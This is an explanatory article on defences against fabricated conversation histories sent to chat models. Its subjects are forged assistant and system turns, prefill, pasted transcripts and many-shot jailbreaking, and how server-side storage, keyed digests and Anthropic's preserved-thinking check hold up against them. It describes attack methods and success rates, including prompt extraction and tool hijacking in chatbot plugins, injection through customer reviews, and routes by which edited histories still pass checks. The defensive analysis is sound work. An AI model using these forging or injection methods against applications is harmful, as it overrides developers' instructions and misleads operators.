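# Defences outside the model against fabricated conversation histories

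## What is a fabricated conversation history, and where can a defence act?

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes each reply from the text sent with the request. That text normally includes a record of the conversation so far: the user's earlier questions, the model's earlier answers, and any instructions from the application's developer. A fabricated history is a record of a conversation that did not happen as shown, presented to the model as real. Someone may invent one to get material that the model's safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse (a "jailbreak"), or to plant a false claim that later replies will build on.

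Developers can defend against fabricated histories by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They can also control the text before it reaches the model by keeping the conversation record themselves, checking it for edits, shortening it, rewriting it, or having another program inspect it. These measures need no retraining, and a provider can use the same ones with many models. How much they help depends a good deal on how the false history gets into the model's input.

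### How a chat request is built

A program, called the client, reaches a chat model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies. Many of these interfaces are stateless, meaning the server keeps no memory between requests, so the client resends the whole conversation each time. The tenth question, for example, arrives with the previous nine questions and their answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the current documentation for the Claude models, describes this as the default, with server-kept conversations available as a trial feature.

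The client sends the conversation as a list of messages and gives each one a role that indicates its source to the model: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for the output of outside software such as a web search. Anthropic tells developers that they may also write assistant messages themselves, and includes an example. Developers have legitimate reasons to do this, such as showing the model sample answers in the right style or continuing a conversation that began with a different model.

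Before the model can process the list, a chat template turns it into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers to show where messages begin and end. The model therefore receives the roles as more text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, formats the same short exchange for two models built on the same base. One template puts markers around the user's messages, and the other puts a marker naming the speaker before every message. The template can then add the marker that opens an assistant reply, and the model continues the sequence from there. If a model needs that marker and the developer leaves it out, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

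### Why an invented promise looks like a real one

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chat assistant on a stateless API. A customer asks about a table and the assistant quotes 400 euros. The customer's software then adds an assistant message to the history, promising 40% off, and follows it with a request to apply the discount. The template puts the invented promise between the same markers as the real quotation, so nothing in the resulting sequence shows which of the two the model generated. The model has no separate memory of the conversation, and when a shop has promised a discount in a dialogue, the most likely continuation is that the shop honours it.

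Safety training may make models more vulnerable to forged assistant messages. *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) hypothesises that this training focuses on scrutinising what users write and leaves text under the model's own label largely trusted.

The claim that a real reply and an invented one look alike needs some qualification for recent models, because a model's own writing has a recognisable style. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. After chat training, entropy was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text than when it continued text from elsewhere. The difference between a model's own replies and other models' replies was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters and clearest at around 70 billion.

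In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted words that contradicted a stable, trivial preference of the model, such as one for independent over blockbuster games. They then asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and none of the untouched replies. With the strongest prompting they tried, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. When they inserted a whole earlier reply, the model went back to its own preference in 28% of trials without reporting the insertion.

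A shop could not rely on a model to recognise its own replies. The cues are odd style and out-of-character opinions, and a genuine reply with "4%" changed to "40%" has neither. The answers also vary between models. On transcripts of programming work, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

### Forged turns, prefill and pasted transcripts

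The discount promise is a forged turn, meaning an invented or edited message under a role that its author does not hold. A person can forge a turn only if they can write to the message list. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish API access, where the client supplies the history, from ordinary web chat, where the user can type only the next message. However, some chatbots on company websites accept whatever history the visitor's browser sends, so some web chat users can forge turns too.

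Prefill is text that the client writes as the opening of the assistant's next reply. The template leaves off the marker that would close the message, so the model continues from the last word. Developers used prefill to fix the format of an answer, such as by supplying the first characters of a data file. It also lets a client start a reply that the model would not have started by itself. Anthropic's interface accepts prefill for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for all later ones. For many uses, the suggested replacement is an instruction in the system message, which Anthropic warns does not guarantee how a reply begins. The interface still accepts assistant messages anywhere but at the end of the list, because they do not count as prefill. The ban also does not change the model's weights. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was slightly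 more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6, although the public interface refuses prefill for both.

A pasted transcript is an invented dialogue written inside an ordinary user message. The user did write the message, so its label is true and only the conversation inside it is false. In the shop example, the customer would type out a supposed earlier exchange, including the promise, and then ask for the discount.

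A provider can stop users from typing the real markers, but Wei and colleagues found that this is not enough. In a basic, harmless test, they placed an invented dialogue in a user message during a real conversation and asked the model to repeat its last reply. With suitable formatting, models returned the invented reply instead of the real one, even where the formatting did not match the model's own markers. Wei and colleagues explain that a model infers the structure of a conversation from its meaning and does not parse the markers strictly, as a conventional program would. Combined with existing jailbreaks, pasted history brought the success rate for disallowed requests to 98% on GPT-3.5, 97% on Llama 2 and 86% on Llama 3, all now old models.

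Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in which every word was under the user label. Passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning still received an average reasoning score of 85%, so style had overridden the label. In a related attack, they put invented reasoning into user messages. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they reworded the reasoning to remove that style but kept the argument.

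Many-shot jailbreaking is the long version of the pasted transcript. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes it as a special case of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. If a prompt contains ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then an eleventh with no label, the model will supply one. Each example is a "shot". In a many-shot attack, the examples are invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so the pattern for the model to continue is compliance. In Anthropic's tests, a handful of examples still led to a refusal, but a very large number, up to 256, did not. The gain from added examples followed a power law, as it did on harmless tasks.

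In-context learning also explains why the attack doesn't need the usual role labels, since a model can pick up a pattern in any consistent notation. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the technical paper behind that account, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) sent the whole dialogue as a single query through the API. They noted that the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not support inserting invented histories, which the standard version of the attack required. They also tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating the dialogue into another language, and replacing the labels with "Question" and "Answer". The attack still worked after each of these changes and, if anything, worked better. A filter that looks for the usual labels would have missed these variants. Training is also an awkward remedy, because Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism that lets models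 learn from honest examples.

### What forged turns achieved, in 2025 and since

In March 2025 Microsoft researchers tested forged turns on 18 models, using a method they named the Context Compliance Attack (Russinovich and Salem, 2025, *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*). They supplied a short invented history in which the assistant had already shown itself willing to discuss a forbidden subject, then let the conversation continue. The attack needed no clever wording or automated search. They used 11 sensitive tasks, gave each task five trials, and counted a success if any trial produced the restricted content. People checked all outputs by hand.

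The attack worked on most tasks against nearly every model. It succeeded on all 11 tasks against both Llama 3.1 models and on six against o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Only the two Llama 2 models resisted it on every task. The any-of-five rule favours the attacker, but it probably doesn't explain the result, since most tasks succeeded on the first trial. A more serious weakness is that the paper gives no figures for the same requests made without a fabricated history. Some models might have completed a few of the tasks anyway, such as writing a rant full of swearing or a story about a fight. Microsoft's blog post on the study, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, has a slightly different results table, with 20 models and ten tasks, but shows the same general pattern.

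Russinovich and Salem blame the stateless design and its trust in whatever history the client supplies. This seems right for forged turns, but the explanation does not cover a transcript pasted into the one field that every user may fill in.

Evidence on newer models is mixed, and none of the experiments below repeats Microsoft's. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) tested false facts instead of harmful requests. Each session began with four truthful turns. In one condition, they then replaced the model's fourth reply with a false claim, presented as the model's own. In the others, they left the reply alone and put the false claim in the next message, framed in various ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini adopted no false claim in 500 sessions. Google's Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the claim in 0.1% of later turns when it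 appeared as the model's own earlier reply, but in 94% when the model was told to treat it as true.

The 0.1% is encouraging, though it may not carry over to the furniture shop. The false claims in that study contradicted facts of mathematics, physics, history, chemistry and geography, which a model can check against what it learned in training. The training data doesn't show whether a shop promised someone a discount last Tuesday. Resisting a false claim about chemistry also differs from resisting a history of compliance. On harmful requests, Ye and colleagues used invented reasoning to reach success rates of 17% to 52% against the three GPT-5 models they tested. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded against those models in at most 4% of cases.

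### From the client to the reply

A defence can act at several points as the shop customer's request is processed, the earliest of which is storage. If the server keeps the conversation, it can ignore any history the client sends, accept only the new user message, and add that message to its own copy. This keeps both the invented promise and any prefill out of the prompt.

If the client still holds the history, the server can run an integrity check, which tests whether the returned history matches the one the system recorded byte for byte. Russinovich and Salem suggest using cryptographic signatures for this. The server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the conversation, then verifies it when the conversation comes back. Adding a promise to the conversation would change the text, so the signature would no longer match.

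Neither measure helps against a pasted transcript, because the customer did send that message and the server will store or sign it as sent. A signature proves only that a record is unaltered, so a signed record can still contain false claims. More generally, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) state in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* that what a check can detect depends on where the false text enters the system, not on its content.

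The next place a defence can act is the template, where messages get their role labels. An instruction hierarchy ranks messages by the authority of their source and uses that ranking to resolve conflicts between them. For example, the shop's system message ("discounts need a code from the manager") takes priority over anything in a user message. The ranking depends on accurate labels, which a forged turn does not have. It also depends on the model identifying a message's role by its label rather than its style, and the experiments with role classifiers cast doubt on whether models do this.

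A length limit acts on the assembled prompt. The server counts the tokens and rejects or truncates any prompt that exceeds the limit. This can hinder many-shot jailbreaking, which needs room for its examples, but not a short fabrication such as a one-line promise of a discount.

Rewriting and classification are the last steps before the model answers. In rewriting, a program (often a second language model) alters the prompt, for instance by summarising or rewording it, so that an invented dialogue no longer has the form of a dialogue. In classification, a separate model checks whether the prompt looks like an attack, and the system blocks or flags it if it does. Both methods work on content, so they can in principle act on forged turns, prefill and pasted transcripts. But they have only the text to go on, so a customer who pastes in a real conversation from last week to complain about it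 will look much like one who made the conversation up.

### Two measures, and how to read them

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model produces what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in documents and reported a mean success rate of 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. A defence that halved both rates would stop about 45 in every 100 attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 5 in every 100 on Claude Sonnet 5.

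How vulnerable a model looks also depends on the attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated search, which refines its prompts as it goes, succeeded in 5.02% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. A single persuasive message, without a search, succeeded in 0.42% and 7.63% of attempts respectively. The newer model therefore looks somewhat weaker than the older one against the automated search, but about eighteen times weaker against the single message.

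An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 20% and five tries, as in Microsoft's design, that chance is 67%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both per-attempt and cumulative figures for one model. In several areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search succeeded in most scenarios. The per-attempt figure matters more to a defender who faces one careless user, while the cumulative figure matters more to one who faces a patient attacker.

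An attack that never succeeds in a small test may still succeed some of the time. In *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, six of ten models followed no forged authorisation in 15 runs of each type. An attack with a true success rate of 18.1% would still fail in all 15 runs about one time in twenty (0.819 to the fifteenth power is roughly 0.05), so zero successes in 15 runs cannot rule out rates below 18.1%.

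The other measure is false positives, which are legitimate requests that a defence blocks, alters or flags. Both measures are needed because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Defences against fabricated histories can wrongly catch legitimate material such as sample answers written by a developer, conversations moved over from another model, and old chats that a user wants summarised. Giovanny and colleagues found that classic pattern-based defences flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

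Attacks are presumably a small share of traffic, so even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can block far more legitimate requests than attacks. If one request in ten thousand contains a fabricated history, a classifier that catches every one of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about a hundred legitimate requests for each attack.

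## Does storing conversations on the server stop forged turns?

If the furniture shop keeps the record of each conversation on its own server, it can ignore any history that a customer sends. When a customer opens the chat, the server gives the browser an identifier for the new record. The browser then sends only that identifier with each new message, and the server adds the message to the record under the user role.

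When the server stores the conversation, customers have no field in which to write an assistant or system turn. The server has to check that the conversation identifier belongs to the customer, or one person could continue another's conversation. The method doesn't depend on interpreting text, so there is no reason for it to block an honest customer who types into the chat box.

In Microsoft's blog post on the Context Compliance Attack, which relied on forged turns, Russinovich states that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are not susceptible because both keep the conversation on their servers. Russinovich bases this claim on the products' design and reports no test of either. The reasoning about the design seems sound, and it shows that a product can be safer than the model inside it. GPT-4o, which ChatGPT was using at the time, completed most of the forbidden tasks when Russinovich and Salem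 supplied the history themselves.

### What eight chatbot plugins left to the browser

Smaller websites often get this wrong. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that add a chat assistant to a website. They found these plugins on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the public web, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. By April 2025 the number was 17,474. The researchers visited 200 sites and found a chatbot that answered on 125 of them.

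Nine of the plugins kept the conversation history out of the visitor's control. Three held it in a continuous connection between browser and server, and six stored it with the website, the plugin's maker or the model's provider. The other eight, used on about 8,000 of the sites, left the history in the browser, which sent it back with each new message. None checked whether the history had changed. All eight let visitors add assistant messages, and seven also let them add system messages.

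Site owners had little chance of noticing the forgeries because their dashboards left out all system messages, real or forged, and kept showing the chatbot's original greeting even when an attacker had replaced it. The flaw went unnoticed for nearly two years, even though two of the affected plugins each had more than ten public reports of ordinary web vulnerabilities.

Kaya and colleagues tried to make live chatbots on 300 sites that used the most popular plugin reveal their system prompts, the developer's hidden instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. A forged system message raised this to 56% and a forged assistant message to 55%, and at least one of the methods worked on 73%. These figures overstate the effect of the forged role, because the forged message also contained an explicit instruction to print the prompt, which the plain request lacked.

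### How much the forged role adds

A controlled experiment separated the effect of the role from the effect of the wording. The researchers built a chatbot like those on the live sites, a sales assistant for a water bottle maker, and ran it on 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. They gave it one of three system prompts, based on prompts they had found in use. The weak prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent and respond positively, with no strict limits. The hardened prompt forbade tasks outside a sales agent's job, and a stricter version also banned writing code.

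They then put the attacker's instructions into a system, assistant or user message and ran each combination ten times. The user-role runs matter most here because they represent a site that stores its own conversations, where the attacker has much the same instructions but can put them only in a user message.

The attacker had three aims. The first was to extract the system prompt. The second was task hijacking, in this case getting the sales assistant to write computer code at the site owner's expense. The third was tool hijacking, in which the chatbot misuses outside software that it controls, in this case by posting a link chosen by the attacker to a company-wide channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs.

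| Attacker's aim | System prompt | Forged system message (5 models) | Forged assistant message (11 models) | User message only (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | Weak | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| | Hardened | 6.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| | Hardened, code banned | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Task hijacking | Weak | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| | Hardened | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| | Hardened, code banned | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
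| Tool hijacking | Weak | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| | Hardened | 4.0 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| | Hardened, code banned | 6.0 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

The system column covers only OpenAI's models, because the Anthropic and Google models accepted only one system message, at the start. This makes the columns slightly harder to compare. For task hijacking under the weak prompt, the OpenAI models alone averaged 9.8 successes with a forged system message, 5.2 with a forged assistant message and none with a user message. All the user-role successes behind the 1.0 in the table came from two Gemini models.

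Kaya and colleagues report that forging makes attacks three to eight times more successful. This can only be a loose summary, because in several settings the user-role attack never succeeded, so there is no ratio to calculate. Their results for combined defences are more informative. With the hardened prompt alone, task hijacking through forged assistant messages still succeeded in 38% of runs. With the weak prompt and the attacker confined to the user role, task hijacking succeeded in 10% of runs. With both defences, it failed in all 110 runs.

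Tool hijacking, by contrast, succeeded even from the user role in 37% of runs under the weak prompt, and hardening the prompt did not help. Results differed sharply between models. The three Gemini models followed the user-role attack in all 90 of their runs, so storing conversations on the server would not have protected an application using them on this task. Claude Sonnet 4 misused the tool in all 30 runs when the instruction came in a forged assistant message, but in none of 30 when it came from the user. The user-role attack succeeded in only 2 of 150 runs on OpenAI's models.

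Changing the tool's instructions did help. The researchers had a language model add rules to them, such as using only the channel and topics already listed, and attack success rates fell by 40% to 75%. A shop whose assistant can issue refunds or send messages would need rules like these as well as a stored history.

The exact numbers deserve some caution because newer models have since replaced all 11, and each setting was run only ten times. The user-role attacks were also blunt instructions, not pasted transcripts, so an attacker limited to the user's field might do better than the last column suggests.

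The researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the flaw in October 2024. The most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, moved its message handling to the server by December. The second most popular still accepts histories from the browser, because "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages", but it now logs a warning when it detects a forged one. The other six still had the flaw when the paper came out. In the April 2025 count, about 5,700 sites used the seven unfixed plugins.

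### What model providers offer

Storing conversations on the shop's server restricts only the shop's customers. The shop's developers, and anyone else with an API key, can still send the model provider whatever message list they like. One of the eight plugins contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site's key to every visitor. Anyone who copied the key could bypass the website.

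To stop key holders from forging turns, a provider would have to store conversations itself and refuse histories from anywhere else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now offer to store conversations, but none of them requires it.

Anthropic released its version, message threads, in beta on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The API stores the conversation, and each later request contains only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. The company presents threads as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies, not as a security measure. The stateless interface remains the default, so clients can still write the conversation history themselves.

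Five minutes is also a short time for someone choosing a table. Once a thread expires, the conversation can presumably continue only if somebody supplies the history again. If the shop's server then takes the history from the browser, the customer can forge turns as before, so a shop that uses threads still needs its own copy of the conversation.

Accepting a history from the browser has become riskier on Claude since Kaya and colleagues ran their experiment. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, accept system messages partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that these take precedence over the original system prompt for the turns that follow. Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web content in them, because the model would treat that text as the developer's instructions.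 A website that forwarded browser-held histories to such a model without checking the roles would let its visitors give instructions with the developer's authority.

Developers can continue a stored OpenAI conversation by passing the identifier of the previous response or by creating a conversation object with its own lasting identifier. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface partly because that interface can manage the history, but developers may still send the history themselves.

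A turn in OpenAI's store doesn't have to come from a model. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* says that the caller can add up to 20 initial items, and that assistant messages are "presumed to have been generated by the model". This is useful for a developer moving old chats into the store, but someone with an API key can also use it to start a stored conversation with invented replies.

Google goes furthest in making storage the normal route. Its *Interactions API*, generally available since June 2026, stores requests by default and lets each new request refer to the previous one by its identifier. Google will launch new models and features there. But developers can turn storage off and send the full history, and Google still supports its older interface. The stored record also leaves out the system instruction, so the caller must send it with every request. A shop has to add that instruction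 on its own server, because a visitor could change one sent from the browser.

### What storage costs

Russinovich and Salem recommended server-side history but warned that storing every user's chats might be expensive. For text alone, the cost looks modest. A conversation of 10,000 words takes up roughly 60 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit in about 60 gigabytes. A large provider has far more conversations than that, many with images and files, but all three now offer server-side history. Google reports that it also lowers the cost of long conversations by making earlier computation easier to reuse. OpenAI, however, still bills customers for all the earlier input tokens in a chain.

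Privacy is the more serious drawback. Some businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's replies once it has answered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists message threads as ineligible for these contracts, even though Anthropic keeps threads encrypted in memory and never writes them to durable storage. A customer with such a contract may still use threads, but the contract does not cover that data. For organisations that Anthropic has set up to handle health records under the US privacy law HIPAA, the API rejects requests that use threads.

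OpenAI has a similar conflict. It keeps stored responses for 30 days by default and conversation objects until the customer deletes them. Under zero retention, it does not store responses even if the customer asks it to, and conversation objects are not eligible for zero retention. Google keeps interactions for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier, and paying customers can choose a shorter period.

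These contracts limit what the model provider may keep, but the shop can still store the conversation in its own database and send the full history with each request. This gives the same protection against forging by customers. Anthropic rejects calls made directly from a browser if the organisation has zero retention, so a shop with that arrangement must run a server anyway. A shop that stores conversations takes on the usual duties of holding personal data, such as securing it and deleting it on time.

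The privacy objection to storing conversations with the provider is weaker for some models. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Claude Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 to version 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. A business that has accepted those terms gives up little more privacy by letting the provider store a thread for an hour.

Storing conversations with a provider also makes it harder to switch to another. API Evangelist (2026), a commentary site on software interfaces, argues that a developer who relies on history held by Google ends up building on Google's interface more than on its model. OpenAI's customers have already had this problem. Kaya and colleagues had suggested OpenAI's Threads feature as one place to protect histories from forgery. OpenAI shut down the interface that included Threads on 26 August 2026, nine months after their paper, according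 to its *Assistants migration guide*. It told developers to move new chats to the replacement interface and declined to provide an automated tool for transferring old ones.

The chatbot vendor OpenWidget chose not to support the replacement. It told customers in *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) that they would lose access to their assistants' chat history once it switched the integration off. A copy in OpenWidget's or the website's own database would have prevented this.

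How much editing and branching users lose depends on how strict the store is. Many people like to reword an earlier question or explore two continuations of the same conversation, and neither requires the client to write an assistant turn. When a user rewords a question, the server can cut the record at that point, add the new wording and ask the model for a fresh reply. It must discard the old reply, which would otherwise appear to answer the new question. For branching, OpenAI lets a new line of conversation start from an earlier stored response while that response remains available.

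A strict store prevents changes to the assistant's side of a conversation, even when developers have good reason to add sample answers, import conversations, or correct a mistaken reply before it misleads the model further. The shop can let its own staff and software make these changes while denying them to visitors. That may be harder for a plugin maker whose customers have built their websites around editable messages, as the second plugin's developers described.

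### What a stored conversation can still contain

A user can still paste a fabricated transcript into a message. The server stores it with the rest of the conversation, so the model receives it again on every later turn. Users of ChatGPT and Copilot can do this too, so Microsoft's statement about those products applies only to forged turns, not to all fabricated histories.

The server itself can also put a stranger's words under the wrong role. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins could copy text from the website into the chatbot's input without separating the owner's text from customers' reviews and comments. Seven of them inserted the copied text as a system message. They also examined 100 online shops using the most popular plugin, and in 13 the chatbot could repeat details from customer reviews.

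In a second experiment, they planted a review containing instructions to search for a rival's product and show the results. With the weak system prompt and no tags around the copied text, the attack worked in an average of 4.1 out of ten runs when the software appended the text to the system prompt, and in 1.3 when it used the tool role, which is supposed to have less authority over the model. Storing the history has no effect on this, because the shop's own software gives the text its false authority. The researchers recommend the tool role for all such text, though even with a hardened prompt the attack succeeded in roughly 5% to 10% of runs.

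Storing conversations on the server cannot stop forged turns when people run a model with public weights themselves. Anyone who runs a copy of Llama or Qwen on their own computer controls both the server and the client, so they can write every turn of the history. A company that offers the same model through a website can still prevent visitors from forging turns there, but not in copies they run elsewhere.

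## Can a provider detect edits to a history that the client stores?

A provider that signs the conversation can leave the record with the client and still detect changes. Russinovich and Salem proposed this as a more scalable alternative to storing every user's chats on a server. Anthropic now runs a similar check on its newest models, but for a different purpose, and an invented history can still pass it.

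### How a keyed digest works

With each reply, the server sends the client a digest, a string of fixed length that a function computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. A plain digest would be useless here, because these functions are public and a customer who changed the history could simply compute a new digest to match. The server therefore mixes a secret key into the calculation. The standard way to do this is called HMAC:

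digest = HMAC(secret key, conversation so far)

Without the key, a forger can only guess the message authentication code. A common version produces a 256-bit code, so each guess has a 1 in 2^256 chance of being right, or about 1 in 10^77.

Suppose the furniture shop's chat works this way. The digests below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

1. The customer asks what the oak table costs, and the assistant answers 400 euros. The server computes a digest of the system prompt, the question and the answer, which comes to 7c1e, and sends it to the browser with the reply.
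2. The customer asks about discounts. The browser returns the first exchange, the digest 7c1e and the new question. The server recomputes the digest from the first exchange, gets 7c1e again and passes everything to the model, which offers 4% off. The server then computes a new digest over both exchanges, b94a, and sends that back.
3. The customer changes "4%" to "40%" in the saved reply and asks the shop to apply the discount. The browser returns both exchanges with the digest b94a. This time the server's own calculation gives 03fd, so it rejects the request before the model sees it.

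The server keeps only the key between requests, which suits businesses whose contracts forbid the provider to retain their data. Computing a digest of a 10,000-word conversation takes well under a millisecond.

The digest must cover each message's role, order and words, or the customer could relabel one of their own messages as the assistant's. The server must also accept only a user message as new material in a request. Otherwise the customer could leave the old record intact and add an invented promise after it. Because the comparison is byte for byte, an honest customer's history will also fail the check if their program changes the spacing or the order of the fields when it saves the conversation.

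### A valid digest does not make a record true

Pasted transcripts pass the check, and so do the assistant's own mistakes. If the assistant misread the price list and really did promise 40%, the digest will match on every later turn. A harmful answer that someone obtained with a jailbreak also passes, because the model did write it. The model will then receive that answer again as its own earlier reply.

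Old records stay valid too. Suppose the assistant promises 40% by mistake and corrects itself in the next reply. The customer can send back the conversation as it stood before the correction, with the digest from that point, and the server's check will pass. Including an account number and a date in the text used to compute the digest would stop people from reusing someone else's conversation or last year's prices. To detect an earlier version of the same conversation, the server must also store the latest digest of each conversation. This takes only about 32 megabytes for a million conversations, but it would also stop honest customers from going back to reword a question unless the server made an exception for them.

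The hardest choice is whether to accept histories that arrive without a digest. Accepting them lets an attacker delete the digest and send anything, but if the server refuses them, developers can no longer supply sample answers or bring in conversations from another model.

The shop can refuse edited histories because its visitors have no good reason to write the assistant's side of a conversation, and its own server can add the greeting and any sample answers. The eight chatbot plugins that left histories in the browser could also have used a keyed digest to detect edits, except where their customers needed to edit messages. Refusing edited histories is harder for a model provider because its customers are developers, many of whom write assistant messages for legitimate reasons.

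For models with public weights, Russinovich and Salem suggest altering the model itself to reject any history without a valid signature. This seems unlikely to work, because someone who runs the model on their own computer also runs the software that would sign its replies. They could use that software to sign invented replies, or retrain the model to ignore the signatures.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking

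Recent Claude models reason in writing before they answer. The API returns this reasoning to the client in a "thinking block", which the client sends back on later turns so that the model can build on its earlier work. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, each block includes a signature that contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The client sees at most a summary.

Since September 2026, Anthropic has also tied these blocks to the conversation around them. According to its help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that each block returns with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the request fails with an error.

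The stated purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Claude's reasoning is especially valuable for this, and encryption alone did not protect it, because the server has to decrypt the blocks for Claude to use them. Anthropic found that a user could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation before a block. Jailbreaks come up only indirectly, in the article's warning that a model trained this way may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

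Anthropic introduced the check in stages, starting with new accounts, where it saw the highest concentration of abuse related to distillation.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Enforced | Not enforced |
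| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Enforced | Enforced |

Anthropic's September guide, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, explained that the API recorded mismatches on older accounts that used Fable 5.1 but did not act on them. It added that later models would enforce the check for everyone.

### How an edited history can still go through

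An edited request can still go through after it fails the check. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says developers can either use a setting that makes the API drop the affected blocks or remove them themselves. The API then accepts the edited conversation, and Claude answers without the reasoning in those blocks. This fits the purpose of the check, since reasoning that never reaches the model cannot leak. It doesn't protect the shop, because the message promising 40% still reaches the model.

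An attacker doesn't need that setting, because the check runs only on requests that include thinking blocks, and a history invented from scratch has none. While a model is waiting for the result of a tool it has called, the client must return the thinking blocks from that turn. Outside tool use, Anthropic lets clients leave out the thinking from earlier turns. The September migration guide includes a sample request for an electronics shop's assistant, whose one earlier reply has no thinking block.

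Keeping the thinking blocks doesn't let the provider detect every edit either, because each block is tied only to what came before it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking*, which shares its name with the help-centre article, explains how to include a reply from another provider's model. The developer adds the reply at the end of the conversation, and Claude's earlier thinking stays valid. That rule doesn't distinguish a reply written by another model from one made up by a person.

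The same rule seems to leave Claude's latest answer unprotected. A response begins with its thinking block and continues with the visible text, so no thinking block follows the latest text yet. Under the documented rule, a client could change "4%" to "40%" in that text without invalidating any thinking block. The thinking block in Claude's next response would then be tied to the altered text.

Preserved thinking does protect the reasoning itself, because the API verifies that Claude generated each thinking block and a client cannot write its own. This matters because Ye and colleagues found that invented reasoning can be persuasive. However, they put the invented reasoning in ordinary user messages, where a check on thinking blocks would not have detected it.

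Anthropic now compares whole conversations with what its models originally saw, but its announcement doesn't show whether this reduces jailbreaks, because it gives no success rates with and without the check. The documented exceptions suggest that there would be little difference. To defend against forged turns, Anthropic would have to check the visible text of every reply and refuse, or at least label, any assistant message that its models did not write.

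OpenAI and Google also give developers encrypted reasoning to send back on later turns. OpenAI returns it in reasoning items, and Google calls its version thought signatures. Encryption keeps clients from reading or rewriting the reasoning, but it protects the rest of the conversation only if the provider also ties the reasoning to the surrounding messages.

### Refusing prefill

A provider can also refuse one kind of client-written text, as Anthropic has done with prefill since Claude 4.6. The server needs no key or digest for this, because it only checks the role of the last message.

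Anthropic used to recommend prefilling Claude's responses. In 2025, its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* advised developers to use the technique to skip introductory remarks, get answers in data formats such as JSON, and keep Claude in character during role-play. It also said that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve the results when Claude was not performing as expected.

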